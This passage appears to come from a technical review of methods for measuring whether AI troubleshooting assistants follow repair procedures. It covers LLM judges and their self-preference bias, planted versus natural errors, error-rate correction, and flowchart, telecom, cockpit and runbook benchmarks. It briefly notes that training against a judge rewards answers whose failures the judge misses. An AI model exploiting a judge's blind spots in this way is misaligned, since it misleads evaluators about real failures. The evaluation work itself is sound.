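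Deleting a step to test a measure usually makes the faulty answer shorter, so the measure may be responding to length rather than to the missing step. A team can check this by replacing the step with a harmless sentence of similar length, such as a remark about why fuses blow, and seeing whether the measure still detects the omission.

### Agreement with trained raters

Overall agreement with human raters is a poor test of a judge when failures are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect rater 98% of the time. The useful figures are the share of faulty outputs that the judge catches and the share of sound outputs that it passes, which Chang and colleagues reported for How2Judge.

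Agreement can also vary by criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had 12 people and a model judge rate 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed on 74–88% of labels for the criteria about causes and actions, but on only about 58% for brevity, which people also found the hardest to rate. A repair team should check omissions, wrong branches and wrong quantities separately, since good agreement on one is weak evidence of good agreement on the others.

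People disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to agree with all of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. That target makes sense only if the raters are good, because two careless raters who both overlook a missing lock-off agree perfectly.

### Judges that favour their own answers

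Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether medical judges favour answers that they wrote themselves. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

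bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Every judge ranks the same answers, so comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of that answer controls for quality. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias persisted with and without a grading rubric, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. It was smaller in simulated consultations, at 0.53–0.62 places.

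The other seven judges always included one from the same model family as the answer's author. If that judge also favoured the answer, 1.22 is an underestimate. There is some evidence that judges favour answers from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found it even when judges graded against a rubric.

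Pass-or-fail scoring against a reference may be less prone to this bias, since Chang and colleagues found the same ranking of models whichever company's judge they used. The safest way to compare two repair assistants is still to use a judge from a third model family, or a panel drawn from several, as Ansari and colleagues advise. Some judges have ties to more than one family. How2Judge, for example, has ties to both Qwen and OpenAI.

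### Planted errors compared with natural ones

A measure can pass all these tests and still fail on the errors that models actually make. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, using summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians.

To plant errors, they changed the conversation and left each summary alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 split the summary into single facts, chose N of them, and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts. For example, if the patient no longer complains of knee pain in the transcript, "knee pain" in the summary becomes a hallucination. Medical scribes checked the 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines. The unedited transcript (N = 0) served as the clean control.

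For the natural errors, four models of different sizes wrote summaries from simple, medium and complex prompts. Clinical experts labelled each statement as a hallucination, an unsupported inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error, and the researchers counted the first three as errors. They then measured how closely each detector's score correlated with the number of errors. The table shows some of the detectors. High-severity errors are those about anything except the patient's age and sex, and the last column comes from a set of news summaries.

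| Detector | Planted | Natural | Natural, high severity | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE (claim extraction and entailment) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore (entailment by sentence) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Model counts the errors in one prompt | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Model lists the errors in one prompt | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
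| Facts from both texts, compared by a model | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from both texts, compared by embeddings (BioBERT) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Facts from the summary, looked up in the transcript by a model | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on planted errors but almost none on natural ones, so someone who chose a detector only by its results on planted errors could have picked it. The methods that extracted facts from both texts before comparing them kept most of their correlation on natural errors, but you can't tell from the planted-error results alone which detectors will do so.

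BN and colleagues suggest that FENICE responded to the heavy editing of the transcripts. Their control doesn't rule this out, because only the transcripts with N = 0 were unedited. A better control would be a transcript the model had rewritten just as heavily without removing any facts. The natural errors also included inferences and misunderstandings, which may be subtler than a wholly unsupported fact.

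Even the best results are modest, since a correlation of 0.37 means the detector's score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. The standard deviation for the model that compared facts was 0.11 on natural errors, so the order of the top methods could easily change. The researchers also used the absolute value of each correlation, which gives a detector credit even if its score moves in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 planted the errors, wrote some of the natural summaries and ran the model-based detectors, so the test lacked an independent judge.

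Planted errors can stand in for natural ones if they are realistic enough. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to generate errors in data tables, and three error detectors scored nearly the same on these as on real errors. Errors in a table, such as a misspelled city, are probably easier to imitate than an assistant's lapse midway through a repair.

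A team can also check whether its method of planting errors could have produced the natural errors it has seen. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 natural mistakes in multiplication and drew 10,000 artificial ones at the same point in each calculation. The artificial errors included nearly all the natural ones. Training on the artificial errors still didn't teach the models to correct themselves, so covering the natural errors doesn't guarantee that planted errors are a good substitute for them.

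Natural failures for the last test should come from a random sample of calls that people have read in full. If the team collects only calls that its detector flagged or that customers complained about, the test will leave out failures that the detector missed and no customer reported.

### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

Once a team knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let c be the share of failures that the judge catches and a its false-alarm rate. The reported rate mixes caught failures with false alarms:

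reported rate = c × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − a) ÷ (c − a)

Suppose a judge with How2Judge's error rates flags 25% of a repair assistant's answers as containing a failure. The judge catches 79.6% of failures (c = 0.796) and wrongly flags 18.6% of sound answers (a = 0.186). The corrected failure rate is (0.25 − 0.186) ÷ (0.796 − 0.186) = 0.105, or about 10%, so most of the flagged answers are false alarms. The same judge would flag 18.6% of answers from an assistant that never failed, and it would understate the failure rate of one that failed in more than about 48% of answers.

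The calculation assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge errs as often on repair answers as on the answers people labelled. It also treats the two error rates as exact, although How2Judge's rates come from only 98 faulty and 102 sound answers. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend puts the corrected rate anywhere from 0 to 20%, however many answers the judge scores.

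Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the answers are sound. Labelling more sound answers would therefore reduce it most. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget suggests labelling about three sound answers for every faulty one here.

The judge may not be needed. If people labelled 200 of the assistant's own answers and found 20 failures, the interval would be about 7–15%, much narrower than the judge's. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that errs equally often on sound and faulty outputs must be right about 85% of the time before its corrected estimate can beat one from the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. A weaker judge can still save money if the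 team can reuse one set of labels for many assistants.

Reusing the judge's error rates is risky when the team wants to compare assistants. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

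The correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The difference c − a, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Since the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Calibrating the formula separately for each model avoided the false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

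A different method, PPI++, starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them. It ranked the right model first but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

Training a model against a judge is likely to change the judge's error rates. Qwen3-4B's pass rate rose by 13.2 points after training with How2Judge as the reward, and dividing by J (0.61) would give 21.6 points. But the training favours answers whose failures How2Judge misses, so the catch rate measured before training is probably too high for the trained model. This makes the 21.6-point figure unreliable.

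### How many alarms are right

The correction gives a rate for a whole set of outputs. Anyone reviewing individual alarms needs to know how many are right, which depends on how common failures are. Suppose a detector with DialFork's error rates checks 10,000 repair conversations, 2% of which deviate from the procedure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that deviate | 188 | 12 | 200 |
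| Sound conversations | 1,225 | 8,575 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,413 | 8,587 | 10,000 |

If 2% of the repair conversations deviate, the detector catches 94% of the deviations, but only 188 of its 1,413 alarms, or 13%, are correct. If 10% deviated, 46% of the alarms would be correct. In DialFork, about 99% would be correct, because the collection has 16 altered conversations for every sound one. With deviations at 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12.5% to about 1.9% for half the alarms to be correct.

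This example assumes that the 2% is correct and that both error rates are the same in real conversations as in simulated ones. The catch rate is the less certain, because a real deviation may last just one turn. If the detector caught only half of the real deviations, fewer than 8% of its alarms would be right. An alarm also counts as right if the conversation deviated anywhere, even if the detector pointed to the wrong turn.

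### Thresholds, weights and severity

In the example, a reviewer reads about 7.5 flagged conversations for each deviation found. At five minutes each, that comes to nearly 40 minutes. It is cheap if the deviation is a missing lock-off and absurd if the agent forgot to thank the caller, so the two need different thresholds. If a detector estimates the probability of a failure, an alarm is worth raising when

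probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed failure)

If failing to catch a skipped lock-off is 99 times as bad as a needless review, the detector should raise an alarm when the probability of a skip reaches 1%. The threshold should be 50% for a skipped courtesy if failing to catch it is only as bad as a needless review.

A team with a fixed number of reviewers can instead rank the conversations by risk and read from the top. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, 15% of the simulated records had errors. Reading the riskiest tenth found 64% of those records, while a random tenth would have found 10%.

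Choosing weights for a combined score also requires comparing the harm of different failures. If a missed lock-off has a weight of 50 and a missed courtesy a weight of 1, an assistant that forgets 50 courtesies scores as badly as one that exposes a user to a live circuit. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because enough missed courtesies would still equal one missed lock-off. It is better to count dangerous failures separately and set a limit for them alone.

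Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded errors this way in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They compared 18 ways of producing clinical notes from consultation transcripts, mostly with GPT-4, and made 25 notes with each. Two doctors checked every note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

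| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The percentages for the two error types are also not directly comparable, because the hallucination rate is based on sentences in the notes and the omission rate on sentences in the transcripts, many of which don't belong in a note. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each.

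For major errors, the framework combines the likely consequence with the likelihood. Consequence has five levels, which depend partly on how many people are affected. The death of one patient is "major", and the death of several is "catastrophic". A repair assistant that tells every customer to open a live pump would belong in the top level, even though each call endangers only one person. Likelihood also has five levels, from errors in under 1% of notes to errors in over 90%.

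Twenty-five notes are too few to place an error in the lowest likelihood level. One prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 12%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 notes with no major omissions. The same prompt produced two major hallucinations. Another produced only one but had ten major omissions, so a team that looked only at hallucinations would choose the wrong prompt. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the earliest of these prompts. Two of them scored the clinical impact of the errors.

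### How small error rates add up

Even with a low error rate per step, many long procedures will contain an error. If each step has an independent error probability p, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with false alarms over many turns. At a 2% error rate, all five active steps of the pump repair are correct 90% of the time, but all steps of a 20-step procedure are correct only 67% of the time. To get 95% of 20-step procedures entirely right, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.26%.

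The error rate per step doesn't determine the share of procedures that are flawless, because errors may not be independent. If an assistant has the wrong manual in 2% of calls, gets every step wrong in those calls and makes no other mistakes, its error rate per step is 2% and 98% of its procedures are flawless. If the error rate were the same but no call had more than one error, only 60% of 20-step procedures would be flawless.

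The clinical notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that 35% of notes contained at least one hallucination. But a single prompt, which had GPT-4 extract facts before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 of the 450 notes. Because the errors cluster, the true share of affected notes is probably lower than 35%.

The formula also treats every error as permanent and equally serious, but a user may notice a wrong instruction and ask about it, and a missed courtesy doesn't spoil a repair. Longer procedures may also be harder at each step. Chang and colleagues found that the number of steps best predicted failure among the simple properties they examined, but this could reflect harder tasks as well as more chances to err. A team with records of complete repairs can count how many contain a dangerous error instead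 of using the formula.

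## Measuring faithfulness in equipment and software troubleshooting

A troubleshooting flowchart already contains most of the information needed for scoring: the steps, the links between them, and the answer that leads along each link. Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, used 12 flowcharts for car and laptop faults to build FloDial, a set of 2,738 conversations between a support agent and a user. They chose paths through each flowchart, drafted an outline of a conversation for each path, and paid crowd workers to rewrite the lines in natural language. As a result, they knew which flowchart step each of the agent's replies was based on.

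The paper's own system, FloNet, searched the flowchart and a set of help answers for the right passage, then wrote a reply from it. On flowcharts from its training data, it found the right passage for 79.3% of replies, but for every reply in only 31.8% of conversations. On two new flowcharts, the figures were 59.0% and 13.3%. A conversation has about eight agent replies, so if errors were independent, only about 16% and 1.5% of conversations would have been free of them. FloNet's errors must therefore have clustered in some conversations.

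When FloNet chose the wrong step on a familiar flowchart, 68% of the time it took the wrong branch, choosing a step that follows the same question as the right one but a different answer.

### From recorded conversations to simulated users

Later datasets added more procedures and conversations. *Turning Flowchart into Dialog* (2023) generated synthetic conversations from FloDial's flowcharts and labelled the purpose of each message. PFDial (2025) took its procedures from process diagrams, with 440 flowcharts for training alone. SOP-Bench added tool calls.

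FloDial's original test scores each reply against a recorded conversation, so a wrong reply has no effect on what the user says next. In *FloCA*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the recording with a simulated user who knows the facts of the case and answers whatever the system asks. They measured whether the system reached the correct end of the flowchart and whether it visited every required step in order. The table gives some of their results on 484 FloDial test cases.

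| Set-up | Correct end reached | All required steps visited in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, flowchart as an image | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5, flowchart as text | 87.2% | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, flowchart as text | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, flowchart as text, with a retriever | 87.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 with FloCA | 91.9% | 90.9% |

Adding a retriever, a program that looks up relevant parts of the flowchart, slightly raised the share of conversations in which Claude Opus 4.1 reached the correct end, but cut the share in which it covered the required steps to nearly zero. If only the final diagnosis had been scored, the retriever would have looked like an improvement.

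In FloCA, the system that Zou and colleagues propose, an ordinary program handles the flowchart and tracks the current step. At each turn, the program gives the language model that step and the links leading out of it, and the model decides which link, if any, the user's message supports. The program then follows that link. If the message supports no link, the model asks again, or answers a how-to question from a help file while the program stays at the same step.

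This design prevents impossible jumps, but the model can still choose the wrong link. Such errors spoiled 8.1% of conversations with GPT-5 and 16.1% with Llama 3.3 70B. The program also can't move backwards, so it can't handle a user who first reports a blown fuse and then finds that the fuse is fine.

FloCA also asks more questions than it needs to. In 134 of the test cases, the user's opening message already answers the first few questions. GPT-5 with FloCA started at the right step in 24.6% of these cases, compared with 67.9% when GPT-5 was given the whole flowchart as text. Asking again is tedious but usually safe, and it doesn't lower the score for required steps because extra steps are allowed.

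### Messages that the procedure does not cover

Real users often say things that flowcharts don't cover. Before building FloDial, Raghu and colleagues examined 100 real support conversations and found that only 57% of the messages followed the flowchart. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a user's message fits no branch, whereas in DialFork it is the agent that leaves the procedure.

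Their formal test uses the procedure's graph. Let v be the current step, o the user's message, and ℓ(e) the observation written on a link e that leads out of v. The message is off-procedure if

o ⊭ ℓ(e) for every link e out of v

where ⊭ means "does not entail". At the pump's inspection step, the two links carry the labels "blown" and "intact". "The wire inside has melted through" entails "blown", so it is on-procedure. "The motor smells of burning" entails neither label, so no step in the manual is a correct answer to it.

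Gil de Avalle and colleagues sort replies to such messages into three outcomes. The table shows what each would look like after the user mentions the burning smell.

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented step (fabrication) | The model names a step that the procedure doesn't contain. | "Drain the pump housing." |
| Forced mapping | The model names a real step, but the message supports no link into it. | "Tighten the motor cable." |
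| Correct abstention | The model names no step, and asks, redirects or escalates. | "The manual doesn't cover a burning smell. Stop there while I ask an engineer." |

These three definitions miss some errors. Suppose the user reports a blown fuse before locking the power off, and the model replies "fit a 10 A fuse". The user's message is off-procedure at that point, but it supports the link into the fuse step, so the reply meets none of the definitions. A scorer should still count the reply as an error because it is dangerous.

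Escalation also needs a rule, because "call a technician" is itself a step in the pump manual. A literal reading of the definition of forced mapping would penalize a model for calling a technician about the burning smell. A team can avoid this by listing the escalation steps that are acceptable at any point.

### How DiagFlowBench works

The benchmark uses 50 flowcharts from the maintenance documents of a consumer manufacturer, which agreed to their release after the researchers disguised them. The flowcharts cover faults in equipment such as conveyor belts, inspection cameras and robots, and average 31 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an operator's messages for selected paths through each flowchart, then rewrote them with the typos and abbreviations of someone typing on a factory floor.

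The researchers then copied each conversation and inserted about two off-procedure messages into the copy. The same model checked the inserted messages and discarded any that did fit a link, and two annotators removed unnatural ones. This left 838 pairs, or 1,676 conversations, with 1,654 off-procedure messages. The operator's messages are fixed in advance, so every model gets the same conversation whatever it replies.

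Ten models received the whole procedure in the prompt and had to name one next action per turn. Their instructions were to choose a step from the procedure, but to suggest none if the operator's observation matched nothing in it. In the table, step accuracy covers ordinary turns, and the next three columns cover off-procedure turns. Recovery is the share of cases in which a model named the right step on the ordinary turn immediately after an invented step or a forced mapping.

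| Model | Step accuracy | Invented step | Forced mapping | Correct abstention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
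| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Every model forced a mapping far more often than it invented a step. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest rate of invented steps but the third-highest rate of forced mapping, so a test that measured only invented steps would have ranked it first. Neither size nor reasoning before answering predicted good results. The older Llama 3.3 did better than both Llama 4 models, and the worst results came from Qwen3 30B, which reasons at length.

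The models also varied widely in recognizing the end of a procedure, from 38.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 98.5% for Qwen3 235B. Differences in wording may explain part of this range. The scoring program matches a reply to a step if they share even a small proportion of their words, and it counts a model as having stopped only if the reply matches no step. "We're finished, the new fuse is in" could therefore count as a failure to stop.

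The recovery figures of 1.0–9.1% are far below the step accuracy of 70–85%, but they don't predict what would happen on a real call, because the scripted operator ignores the bad advice and carries on with the original repair. A real operator might follow the advice or question it. A fair comparison would be step accuracy on the turn after a correct abstention. For those turns, the paper reports only that models wrongly declined to name a step at most 0.5% of the time.

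### How far to trust the forced-mapping rates

Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, sorted the off-procedure replies into the three outcomes. None of the ten models tested was from Anthropic, which removes the most direct source of self-preference bias. Two doctoral students labelled a sample of 100 replies (kappa 0.83), and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. The judge's kappa with the settled labels was 0.79, almost as high as the kappa between the students.

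Most of the disagreements were about whether a loosely worded reply had named a step. Gil de Avalle and colleagues estimated how much such mistakes could change each model's forced-mapping rate. The largest shift was 8.7 points, for Qwen3 30B, and the models' ranking stayed the same. However, the sample of 100 replies included only about ten from each of the ten models, too few to measure the judge's accuracy on any one model.

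The judge also wasn't given the step the operator had reached. It was given the list of steps, the message and the reply, and it treated the message as off-procedure. If the earlier checks missed a message that did fit a link, the judge would mark the correct step as a forced mapping.

A model can be right to abstain and still reply poorly. It gets the same credit for saying "That isn't in the procedure" as for telling the operator to stop and fetch an engineer, even if the operator has just reported a crack in a part. For safety-critical equipment, a team would need a separate score for what the model does after it declines.

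### Why wording close to the manual raises the risk

The off-procedure messages fall into three categories, and every model forced a mapping most often on coverage gaps and least often on unrelated questions.

| Category | Example | Forced mapping across models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The operator sees a new scoring mark on a guide rail. | 24.0–78.2% |
| Undocumented malfunction | A part is in the right position but has a crack. | 11.8–65.7% |
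| Unrelated question | The operator asks where to find the site's lockout procedures. | 0.3–42.7% |

GPT-OSS 120B forced a mapping on 59.2% of coverage gaps but only 0.6% of unrelated questions. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared vocabulary. A message about a guide rail resembles the manual's steps about guide rails, and a model may treat the resemblance as a match. If this is right, the risk of a forced mapping is greatest for operators who have learned to use the manual's vocabulary.

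However, the three categories differ in their relevance to the diagnosis as well as in vocabulary. A scoring mark on the rail has some bearing on the diagnosis, so continuing with the repair is a more plausible reply to it than to a question about paperwork. Wording the same coverage gaps in both the manual's terms and everyday language would separate the effect of vocabulary from that of relevance.

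*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance recommendations, offers some support for the vocabulary explanation. It found that leading models picked up the surface vocabulary of faults in heating and cooling equipment more reliably than the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

The prompt also contributed to forced mapping, because telling a model to name a step and also to decline when none fits creates a conflict. A rerun of the off-procedure turns used a prompt built around the decision to abstain, and covered only the three models that already abstained most. Forced mapping fell from 15.7% to 9.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 22.1% to 11.6% for Nemotron 3 Super, and from 25.6% to 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

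A clearer prompt therefore roughly halved the forced mappings, but about one message in ten still led to one. The rerun covered only off-procedure turns, so it doesn't show whether the new prompt would also make models decline messages that the procedure covers. A team that adopts such a prompt should also test it on those messages.

### A check that can catch forced mapping

Many safeguards against hallucination check whether the model's answer appears in the source document. These checks can't catch forced mapping, because a forced mapping is by definition a real step. "Tighten the motor cable" is in the pump manual word for word, so its claim support rate is 100%.

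Suppose the user is at the inspection step and reports the burning smell. A checker could apply any of these tests, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | "Drain the pump housing" | "Tighten the motor cable" | "Restart the pump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step is in the manual. | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A link leads to it from the current step. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The user's message supports that link. | Fails | Fails | Fails |

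Only the last test catches all three errors. It needs the current step, the labels on the links out of that step, and the user's latest message. It accepts a reply only if the message entails the label on the link to the step that the model named. FloCA's program works the same way, except that it makes the decision before the reply instead of checking it afterwards.

The last test still depends on judging entailment. A language model used as the judge may be misled by the same shared vocabulary, and Zou and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes were when choosing between two links. A different model, or a small classifier trained on messages people have labelled, would be less likely to repeat the first model's mistake. A team can test the checker by giving it real off-procedure messages with each of the steps that follow the current one, and counting how many it accepts.

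### Telecom support

None of the ten models in DiagFlowBench is among the leading models of late 2026, so its rates describe an older generation. Tests on related tasks measure different failures, but they show that newer models still skip steps.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a telecom test in which the user has to do part of the work. A simulated customer has a phone with no service, slow data or failing picture messages, and only the customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone. The agent can look up and change the account. The researchers combined small faults into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 for the benchmark.

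GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. These models date from early 2025. When GPT-4.1 controlled the phone itself instead of guiding a customer, its success rate rose by 18 percentage points, and o4-mini's rose by 25. Guiding another person was evidently a large part of the difficulty. The score depends only on the final state of the phone and account, not on the steps taken to reach it.

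Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, audited the steps directly. Two of them separately wrote rules from the telecom policy and support manual, then reconciled their versions. The rules include identifying the customer, diagnosing before changing anything, getting consent, and checking that the fix worked. They used these rules to check GPT 5.4 on 40 of the tasks, with four runs of each. The first column below can be derived from the other two.

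| Set-up | Right outcome | Share of those runs that met every rule | Right outcome and every rule met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 49% | 35.4% | 17.5% |
| A guard checks each account change (PolicyGuard) | 55% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| A second model tracks the whole workflow (PolicyGuide) | 89% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

Without guidance, nearly two-thirds of the runs that solved the customer's problem broke at least one rule, although successful runs met 86.4% of the individual rules that applied to them.

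A guard on account changes didn't help the model follow the procedure because much of a telecom repair consists of asking the customer to check something, waiting for the answer and trying a fix on the phone, none of which changes the account. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the airline and retail policies.

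Giving GPT 5.4 the workflow graph in its own prompt helped much less than having the second model keep track of the workflow. GPT 5.4 solved 32.5% of the tasks in all four runs with the graph in its prompt, 25.0% without it, and 67.5% with the second model. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyGuide because its designers also wrote the rules, and both the rules and its graph come from the same policy. This doesn't affect the finding that an unguided agent usually broke a rule before reaching the right outcome.

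### Aircraft and vehicles

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. The model reads instruments and sets switches in a simulated cockpit while a human pilot flies. To succeed, the model must reach every required final setting without ever breaking a safety rule. A violation still counts if the model later restores the switch. The procedures are for operating aircraft rather than maintaining them, but the scoring would suit either.

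Each of the twelve models attempted 73 tasks three times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6% of runs, but succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of the tasks. In two-thirds of the failed runs across all models, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting the engine, but missed another required setting. Models often omitted steps that they had carried out in another run of the same task, so they must have been able to perform them.

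Of the 1,044 cockpit runs that reached every final setting, 20 (about 2%) broke a safety rule, whereas most successful runs in the telecom audit broke a rule. The two tests differ in both their rules and their simulators. The cockpit simulator restarts an engine only if the model has already met the conditions for a restart, so many shortcuts fail. A final result is better evidence of a sound procedure when the equipment, or its simulation, enforces the prerequisites.

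The models did not receive the aircraft handbook, so the results measure how well they knew the procedures or could work them out, not how well they follow a document. Some of their mistakes resembled the 13 A fuse case. Several models gave similar reasons for an action, which were plausible for aircraft in general but conflicted with the handbook for that aircraft.

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) had testing tools search for failures in assistants that answer from vehicle manuals, including one supplied by BMW. The organizers used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, partly because it was fast and cheap. The model's F1 was 0.824 on 1,000 checked examples, so a person should confirm any failure it reports before an engineer acts on it.

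### Runbooks for software incidents

When an online service fails, engineers often follow a runbook, a written guide to diagnosing one kind of incident. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes benchmarks that test diagnosis from stored data or test repairs to a live system, and separately lists work on following runbooks.

*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 runbooks from nine teams at Microsoft. Most had between 5 and 15 steps. In one, the engineer looks up the most common error, checks whether it is a known problem, looks for recent code changes, and checks whether another service is the cause. Depending on the results, the runbook ends with a known issue, a rollback of the code change, a transfer to another team, or a call for further investigation.

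StepFly turns each runbook into a graph before any incident occurs. During an incident, a program decides which steps are due, and language models carry them out. The system succeeded in about 94% of tests with GPT-4.1 and 84% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, well above the rates for simpler agents using the same runbooks.

The simpler agents could choose the right step and still carry it out incorrectly. Runbooks contain database queries, averaging 27 lines, with gaps for incident details. Models sometimes ignored the supplied query and wrote their own, or dropped one of its conditions. Step recall would miss these errors because the agent still ran a query at the right moment. StepFly extracts the queries in advance and uses a program to fill in the gaps, so the model never has to rewrite them.

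About 46% of the runbooks listed some steps in sequence even though engineers could carry them out at the same time. The reference for these runbooks should therefore be a partial order.

### When an expert leaves the manual

A skilled technician may have good reason to depart from the manual, and a model that keeps to the written steps could then make the repair worse. In the Microsoft study, two researchers and two engineers examined the 92 runbooks line by line (kappa = 0.78) and found instructions too vague to carry out, wrong next steps, missing inputs and faulty queries. An agent that followed such a runbook exactly would score perfectly on faithfulness and could still fail to diagnose the incident.

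Experience alone is not a reliable guide either. In *DiagnosticIQ*, practitioners who had worked with air-handling units correctly answered 43.8% of the questions about them, and those who had worked with chillers correctly answered 41.7% of the chiller questions. The best participant scored 67.5%. These scores suggest that a model shouldn't accept a departure from the manual merely because the user sounds experienced. They don't show that technicians are usually wrong to depart from it, since written questions about fault patterns may underrate people who can see and hear the machine.

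A scorer can handle much of this by recording who made the decision. If an electrician uses a listed alternative to the lock-off, such as the breaker panel, the model should accept it. If the electrician wants to skip isolation, the model can state that the manual requires isolation and decline to give the next step. The model has not departed from the procedure in either case.

A model that departs on its own initiative needs stricter treatment, because it can't inspect the pump and the user may assume its advice comes from the manual. Forced mapping is especially misleading, since a user who looks up the step will find it in the manual. A model that says "this isn't in the manual, but a burning smell may mean the motor is overheating, so leave the power off" lets the user judge the advice. The scorer can record this as an open departure and send it to a technician for review.

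Those reviews can also improve the reference. If several users report a burning smell and technicians keep giving the same advice, the manual needs a branch for it. Once that branch is added, the correct response to the same message is to name the new step instead of abstaining.

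## Measuring faithfulness in triage, first aid and clinical advice

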